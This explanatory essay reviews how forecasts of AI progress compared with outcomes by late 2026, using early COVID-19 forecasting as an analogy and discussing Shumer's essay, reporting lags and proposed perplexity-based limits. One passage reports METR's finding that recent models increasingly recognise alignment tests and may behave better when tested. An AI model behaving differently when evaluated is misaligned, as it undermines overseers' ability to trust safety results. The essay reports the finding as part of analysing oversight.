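Forecasts about AI's effects outside the laboratory have a worse record in the other direction. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million self-driving taxis on the road the following year, and it had none. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent predictions. By September 2026 it had settled five and marked four as misses:

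- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by 2021.
- Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, expected AI to write 90% of code by 2025.
- Musk expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025.

The only hit was the forecast of a gold medal at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad. Three of the misses came from heads of AI companies, which seems to contradict Todd's finding that such leaders were only slightly too optimistic. But the site marks a forecast as missed whether the event comes six months late or never. Todd suggests reading a leader's "in six months" as six to 18 months, which would turn some of these misses into near-hits, but not Hinton's forecast or the one about a million taxis.

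Technology spreads more slowly than it improves because people have to adopt it. The superforecaster who discussed the mathematics question compared AI to a battery that charges faster than it discharges. He expected self-driving cars to take over eventually, but thought they would have to meet one city's rules after another. Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI would have no large effect on national output or employment by now. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, as quoted by Epoch AI, wrote that models become impressive at the rate optimists predict but useful at the slower rate sceptics predict.

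Revenue doesn't fit that pattern, since forecasters keep underestimating it. Use at work doesn't fit it either. Most of the panel expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. *AI 2027*, a scenario many readers thought wildly aggressive, put the largest AI company's annual revenue rate at $38 billion in September 2026. Anthropic's was about $65 billion, even though events overall had moved at only 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. Companies' spending on AI seems to be growing faster than AI is changing how many people they employ.

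Politics has been even harder to predict. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, an essay from 2021. The essay's technical forecasts held up, including those about chatbots, AI agents and the cost of training them, but most of its political, geopolitical and cultural forecasts did not.

### Which forecasts people score

This record may overrepresent dramatic failures, because people remember forecasts that went wrong, such as the superforecasters' 2.3% for the Olympiad and their 3% in February 2020. The results also depend on which forecasts a collection includes. The AI Forecast Ledger logs "the loudest public predictions", which tend to be bold, so it contains mostly overestimates of progress. Forecasts on benchmark questions tend to be underestimates, because question writers choose tests on which AI does badly but might improve, and companies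 then work on those tests.

Scoring forecasts before their deadlines also biases the results toward finding them too low. A record test score can only rise, so a forecast for December may be proved too low by September, but it can't be proved too high until the year ends. When Todd wrote in October, his one forecast that looked too optimistic, $225 billion of revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026, was still unresolved.

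The best protection against cherry-picking is to fix the questions in advance and report all the answers, as the 2022 tournament and the 2025 survey did. In the 2025 survey, four of the five test scores beat the median forecast, two of them only narrowly. Four out of five would happen by luck about one time in six, so this is weak evidence of any bias among people who followed AI closely. The superforecasters' average of 9.7% on the tournament's AI questions is much harder to explain by cherry-picking, because the institute chose those questions in 2022.

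Forecasts look better in large collections. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million settled questions on four platforms, where predicted probabilities generally matched how often events happened. The exceptions included some highly consequential subjects. So the objection is right that dramatic misses are weak evidence about forecasting in general, but that doesn't excuse the misses on AI.

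### Compared with 2020

In 2020, infectious disease modellers predicted the scale of the pandemic better than superforecasters did, and experts did far better than the public. The ranking was similar for AI progress in the 2022 tournament, where experts were more accurate than superforecasters and both were more accurate than the public. The median forecasts were too low in both cases.

Specialists did not always forecast well, however. The researchers who forecast that AI would solve a hard mathematics problem in 2054 had all published at leading AI conferences, and they were wrong by 28 years. By spring 2026 the superforecasters had overtaken the panel's broader group of experts on time horizons. In 2020, practised amateurs on Metaculus similarly matched or beat modellers on several questions once the epidemic was under way. Generalists seem to lag most at the start of a fast change and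 to catch up after a few visible misses.

Forecasts of AI progress and of early COVID-19 missed for several of the same reasons. Forecasters started from old data, such as OpenAI's August revenue for AI and case counts that lagged infections for COVID-19. They relied on past events that didn't reflect what was new. They also projected slower growth than the recent trend implied, which is why simple extrapolation did so well in both.

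In February 2020, reported COVID-19 cases outside China had been doubling every five or six days for weeks, so a forecaster could have come close by extending that trend. But a forecaster who extended the trend in AI progress since 2019 would still have guessed too low, because the pace rose in 2024.

The greatest surprise came in mathematics. AI had solved hardly any famous open problems before 2026, so forecasters had no trend to extend. They had to judge whether skill on problems with known answers, such as those in FrontierMath, would carry over to open problems, and most judged wrongly. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving problems with known answers and finding something new.

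## Does the comparison with February 2020 hold, and what should AI watchers do?

Some people who follow AI think the public is about to repeat the mistake of early 2020. The most widely read version of that argument is "Something Big Is Happening", a February 2026 essay by Matt Shumer, who runs a company that makes AI writing tools. The critic Pedro Pavón wrote in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay* that it had been read over 70 million times.

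### Shumer's essay and its evidence

Shumer asked readers to remember the weeks when a few people were talking about a virus overseas and stockpiling toilet paper seemed eccentric. In *Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026), the version that Fortune ran, he wrote that AI was in the "this seems overblown" phase of something much bigger than COVID-19.

Shumer's main evidence was his own work. He would describe an app in plain English, leave his computer for four hours, and come back to a finished product that the AI had tested by clicking through it. He expected people in law, finance, medicine and other office jobs to have the same experience soon. He cited Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. The longer original, *Something Big Is Happening* (Shumer, 2026), also cited METR's doubling times and OpenAI's statement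 that one of its models had helped create itself.

Shumer advised readers to pay $20 a month for the best models, practise with them for an hour a day, build up savings and be careful with debt. He sells AI products, so he stood to gain from that advice. That is a reason to check his claims, but it doesn't show they were wrong. Stéphane Bancel of Moderna also stood to gain from taking the virus seriously in January 2020, and he was right. Shumer's track record is a better reason for caution. Two Guardian journalists recalled that he had once falsely announced the world's "top open-source model".

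Pavón objected that the evidence was almost entirely personal. METR's test of Claude Opus 4.6, one of the two models Shumer recommended, allows a rough check. METR put the model's time horizon at about 12 hours. With a β of 1 in METR's curve, the model would complete three-quarters of tasks that take a person four hours. But models work faster than people, so a task that takes a model four hours unattended would probably take a person closer to 12. Shumer's report that the result was "usually perfect" is therefore more favorable than METR's results, although he chose his own tasks and was the only judge of them.

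The bigger leap was generalizing from programming to law and medicine. A computer can check the answers in programming, so a programmer's experience with AI is a poor guide to what a lawyer will find.

### What had happened by December 2026

| What Shumer wrote in February | The position in early December |
|---|---|
| The debate about whether AI had hit a wall was over | Right: the best FrontierMath score rose from 41% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September |
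| If AI "kind of works" at something today, it will almost certainly do it near perfectly in six months | Right for many tests that a computer can score, wrong so far for open-ended research |
| AI could be capable of massive disruption by the end of 2026 | Impossible to score, because he named no measure |
| Half of entry-level white-collar jobs could go in one to five years | Open until 2031, with no large effect on national employment so far |

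Some of the evidence on open-ended research comes from *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* by Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026). They tested whether AI agents could do AI research with no fixed answer, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on easily checked tasks and on open-ended ones, and plan to repeat the test with better models.

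The calm in employment is weak evidence against Shumer, because firms take a long time to change how they work. Nicolle Weeks, who directs AI communications at the insurer Manulife, collected examples in *Fact checking AI claims* (Weeks). Morgan Stanley began piloting an AI assistant for its financial advisers in 2021 and finished the rollout in 2023. Weeks concluded that even leading firms need 18 to 36 months. A firm that started in February 2026 would finish between August 2027 and February 2029. In 2020 deaths lagged infections by about 18 days, so death counts reflected past infections, and employment figures may lag AI by years.

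The same delay weakens Shumer's opening comparison, in which the world changed in about three weeks. By the end of 2020, ten months after February, the United States had recorded 336,802 COVID-19 deaths. Nothing comparable happened in the ten months after his essay.

### Spread by default and spread by choice

Institutions can slow both a virus and AI, but a virus spreads if they do nothing, while a firm uses AI only if somebody there decides to. Pavón put the contrast more strongly, calling COVID-19 "indifferent to human institutions" and AI a technology that has to pass through markets, regulation, purchasing and liability rules. He was right about AI but overstated the case about the virus, because institutions in South Korea and Taiwan held it back.

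Shumer conceded part of this. He wrote that compliance, liability and institutional inertia would slow AI in heavily regulated industries, though he thought they would only delay it. Kapoor and colleagues expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of AI's impact will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. For example, AI may find new drugs faster, but clinical trials will still take years. They don't think such obstacles are permanent, and they want researchers to study how to make drug testing quicker.

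Their argument is weakest when applied to AI companies themselves. A company that uses its models to build better ones doesn't need a customer, purchasing department or outside regulator to agree. Someone who wants to misuse a model doesn't need an organisation's approval either. February 2020 is therefore a better comparison for AI research and misuse than for jobs, although the evidence that AI is speeding up its own development is still mixed.

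AI's effects are also less evenly spread than COVID's. Coogan, in *AI Is Not Covid*, noted that almost anyone could catch the virus, while changes in software reach some jobs long before others. Patients still want a human surgeon to operate on them, for example. One reader called AI "reverse COVID" because people who work with their hands or face to face have the least to worry about.

### Speed and reporting delay

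Reported cases outside China doubled every 3.8 days in early March 2020. METR's time horizon, which measures how long a task AI models can do, has doubled about every 129 days since 2023, which is 34 times slower. Cases could double about eight times in the month that Britain lost in 2020, while eight doublings of the time horizon take nearly three years. That gives governments far more time to react, though laws also take years to pass. Twice as many cases also meant roughly twice as many deaths, but nobody knows how many more jobs would be lost or accidents would happen if the time horizon doubled.

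Outsiders learn of changes in AI after a much longer delay than they learned of COVID-19 infections, though the two delays are similar when measured in doublings. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than before. People could use the released models in the meantime, but the measurements reached them nine months after the change, which is about two doublings of the time horizon. In China in January 2020, confirmation came about 13 days after infection, or roughly three doublings of the epidemic.

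The delays have different causes. In 2020 nobody knew the true number of infections, but AI companies know their own results. Under its agreement with Anthropic, METR could tell readers whether its findings depended on evidence the company had removed, but could not publish that evidence. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that publishing the loss figures gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood. Companies choose this delay for commercial reasons, so a law or an agreement between them could shorten it.

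### Ceilings, benefits and endings

Coogan disliked the analogy mainly because COVID-19 followed a logistic curve. The virus was bound to run out of people to infect, while AI has far more room to grow. He expected AI's effects on daily life to arrive as a series of S-curves, with bottlenecks and time for people to adjust.

Coogan was right about the difference, though neither ceiling was visible early on. In 2020 epidemiologists could at least calculate one from R₀ and the size of the population. There is no such formula for AI, and its limits may be closer than Coogan thought. He estimated that less than 1% of the energy people use goes to AI. If the share is 1% and doubles every year, AI would need all of today's energy supply in under seven years. Long before that, growth would depend on how fast companies could build power stations and make chips more efficient.

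AI has many benefits to weigh against its harms, whereas the virus had none. Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI, but that’s the only thing...*, describe a father who used Google's Gemini to research his son's illness, and a health system that uses AI to find urgent messages from patients. These are anecdotes, like Shumer's evidence, but they matter because delaying AI also delays its benefits. Chilson and Frazier thought opening with a deadly pandemic was bound to frighten people, and that frightened voters push legislators towards restrictions. Both are at the Abundance Institute and favour fewer limits on AI, so they have an interest in the argument too.

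Forecasts about the 2020 outbreak could also be checked quickly. People could see on 20 March whether WHO's case count had passed 200,000, and by the end of that month nobody could still think the outbreak was small. There is no such date for AI, so a person who expects it to transform the economy and a person who doesn't can both still believe they are right in 2030.

### Splitting totals and correcting undercounts

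China's flat case count hid growth elsewhere, and an overall AI score can hide growth in the same way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noticed that OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Nearly all the company's progress in that time came from later stages of training. Someone who watched only the loss would have thought that AI had stalled, while METR's time horizon was doubling every few months.

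Since February 2026 the same person could make the opposite mistake and think AI is improving seven times as fast. METR estimated the overall acceleration at 1.9 times for Anthropic and 1.4 times for all developers together. Pretraining, later training, easily checked tasks and open-ended tasks are therefore worth following separately.

Tracking more data series produces more false alarms, just as trying many break dates does, so a jump in one series should prompt a look at the others. Epoch AI checked four measures for the 2024 speed-up. The one that didn't show it gave models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training had not focused on.

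Published scores also lag, as case counts did. If the latest result is six months old and the time horizon doubles every four months, the current horizon is about 2.8 times the published one. This correction can greatly overshoot, as the curve that projected 47 million cases did, so a careful analyst also reports the raw figure. Companies could make the estimate unnecessary by publishing current measurements. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of its AI research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power.

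Safety tests can also undercount bad behaviour, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. METR reported in November that recent models are increasingly able to tell tests of their alignment from tests of their ability, often because the situation looks fake. A false alarm about safety does fairly little harm, since it leads to more testing. Over-correcting a forecast about jobs could do more harm if it persuades someone to abandon a career that would have lasted.

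### Probabilities, reference classes and mechanisms

"One to five years" is a range without a probability, so nobody can score it. A better version would name an official employment series and give, say, a 15% chance that it will fall to half its February 2026 level by February 2031. Readers could then compare it with other forecasts and check the result.

Forecasting questions need a range of answers wide enough to show disagreement. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's revised data, gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months for recent models, against seven months in METR's original estimate. Starting from a horizon of 16 hours today, models would reach 52 hours in a year at the slower pace and 172 at the faster. A question with a maximum of 100 hours would hide that difference, as Metaculus' maximum of 100,000 infections did in January 2020. The drawback of a wide range is that people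 often put a few per cent on an extreme outcome without much thought, and a headline may mention only that outcome. Publishing the median next to it helps.

The choice of reference class matters as much for AI as it did for the virus. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), compares AI with electricity and the internet. Weeks notes that electricity took 50 years to transform manufacturing and that the internet took over 20 to have its effect. But most forecasts of AI test scores have been too low since 2022, which suggests a different class, where people usually expect too little.

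Suppose a forecaster thinks that half of entry-level office jobs have a 2% chance of disappearing by 2031 if AI spreads like electricity, and a 30% chance if it spreads as fast as its test scores have risen. If the forecaster puts 70% weight on the first class and 30% on the second, the combined chance is

0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 30% = 10.4%

Nine of those 10.4 points come from the second class. Someone who gave it a 10% weight would get 4.8%, so two people who disagreed only about the weights could get estimates that differ by a factor of two. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) discuss why it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*, the scenario of very rapid progress. This kind of disagreement is a good reason to publish the estimate for each class as well as the average. If the alarming class turns out to be wrong, readers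 can see how much of the false alarm came from it.

AI watchers can look first at the kinds of work expected to change soonest. Weeks cites estimates from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, of how soon AI will change different kinds of work: one to two years for software and customer service, three to five for finance and legal research, and five to ten or more for health care and teaching. If those estimates are right, changes in software and customer service should be clear by early 2028. If no clear changes have appeared by then, the later dates deserve less trust. Customer service jobs can also disappear in a recession or move abroad, so a fall in one country would be weak evidence of AI's effect.

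### Tracking the rate of change

OpenAI's loss figures show why the level of a measure isn't enough. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next one. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. GPT-3.5's loss on OpenAI's private code was about 0.99, a perplexity of 2.7, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76, a perplexity of 2.1. Pachocki, the chief scientist, expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70.

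The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate but takes less than five months at the new one. A government that plans to have rules ready "by 0.70" needs to know the rate to work out how much time it has.

The acceleration could be smaller than it looks. Cotra and colleagues had only 13 models, fitted the break after seeing the data, and left OpenAI's newest internal model out of the fit. Mowshowitz mentions that the philosopher Toby Ord suspected a measurement artifact, and that OpenAI admits its test text is short. In three months the loss should fall by 0.039 at the new rate and by 0.006 at the old one, so one or two more models, ideally tested on a second text, should soon help show whether the alarm was false. Meanwhile, watchers can reasonably make cheap preparations and postpone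 expensive measures.

### Deciding in advance what a result will trigger

In February 2020, Britain had a worst-case scenario and an estimate of its probability, but it had not decided what evidence would make it act. Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed something similar to such a decision for AI on 30 November 2026, in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. Companies would agree on limits to AI's capability relative to people, and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Perplexity would help measure how close companies were to each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

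The proposal is not yet a working trigger. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

The measure also depends on how a model splits text into tokens. David Manheim noted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (2026) that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two equally good models each have a total loss of 1,000 on the same 1,000 words. One splits the text into 1,300 tokens, so its loss per token is 0.77, and the other splits it into 1,600, so its loss per token is 0.63. A limit of 0.70 would stop only the second. Dividing by words instead of tokens would solve this, and OpenAI staff replied that such adjustments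 were easy.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to OpenAI on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve but thought a limit based on loss would have serious drawbacks. Loss covers only pretraining, so it misses whatever a model learns from reinforcement learning afterwards. In his example, reported in the Rupture Brief, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had the same loss of about 0.904 but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. If that index works like Epoch AI's, the gap is about a year of progress at the recent pace. Kaplan warned that limiting pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

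Zach Stein-Perlman, a reader of Manheim's post, also objected that a company could deliberately worsen its perplexity score while barely hurting the abilities it cared about. He preferred to cap computing power. Manheim thought perplexity was harder to manipulate than most measures, but agreed that a limit on pretraining alone would not be enough.

Any trigger depends on someone noticing the danger. When METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report in October 2026, it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models was low, but it was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. A rule such as "pause if our assessment finds high risk" could fail the way American testing did in February 2020, when doctors tested mainly people with a link to China and found few other cases. A safer rule, like Altman and Brockman's, puts the burden of proof on the developer, so that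 missing evidence delays the next step.

That rule will sometimes delay a harmless model. OpenAI wrote that pausing its most capable models in September came "at a real competitive cost". A shared limit would spread that burden, but only if someone checks that everyone complies. Kaplan favours outside evaluators inside the companies. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei has asked for a law requiring such evaluators, with access like an employee's, and for a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

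Triggers fixed in advance may also reduce the fatigue that repeated warnings cause, because a threshold everyone agreed on beforehand is harder to dismiss as one more alarm. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, counts at least one surge of alarm about AI safety every year since an open letter in 2023 called for a pause. Most of those warnings were about later years, so they haven't been proven wrong, but people who keep hearing them may stop listening.

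The actions should grow with the evidence, since an expensive measure needs a higher probability of danger to justify it than a cheap one does. The examples below use invented thresholds:

| Result | Action | Cost if the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| A model completes half of a set of month-long tasks | A government hires staff who can test AI models | A few salaries |
| Entry-level software jobs fall 10% in a year while other employment holds steady | The government expands retraining and unemployment insurance | Wasted spending, mostly recoverable by ending the scheme |
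| Outside evaluators find that a developer's loss on a shared text is below 0.70 | The developer trains no stronger model until they accept its monitoring | Months of delayed benefits, and an advantage for companies that ignore the rule |

The first action is sensible even if the chance of serious trouble is a few per cent. The third needs much stronger evidence that a lower loss means more danger, and checks that also cover reinforcement learning. All of them need a review date, because tests become too easy for newer models and companies change how they train.
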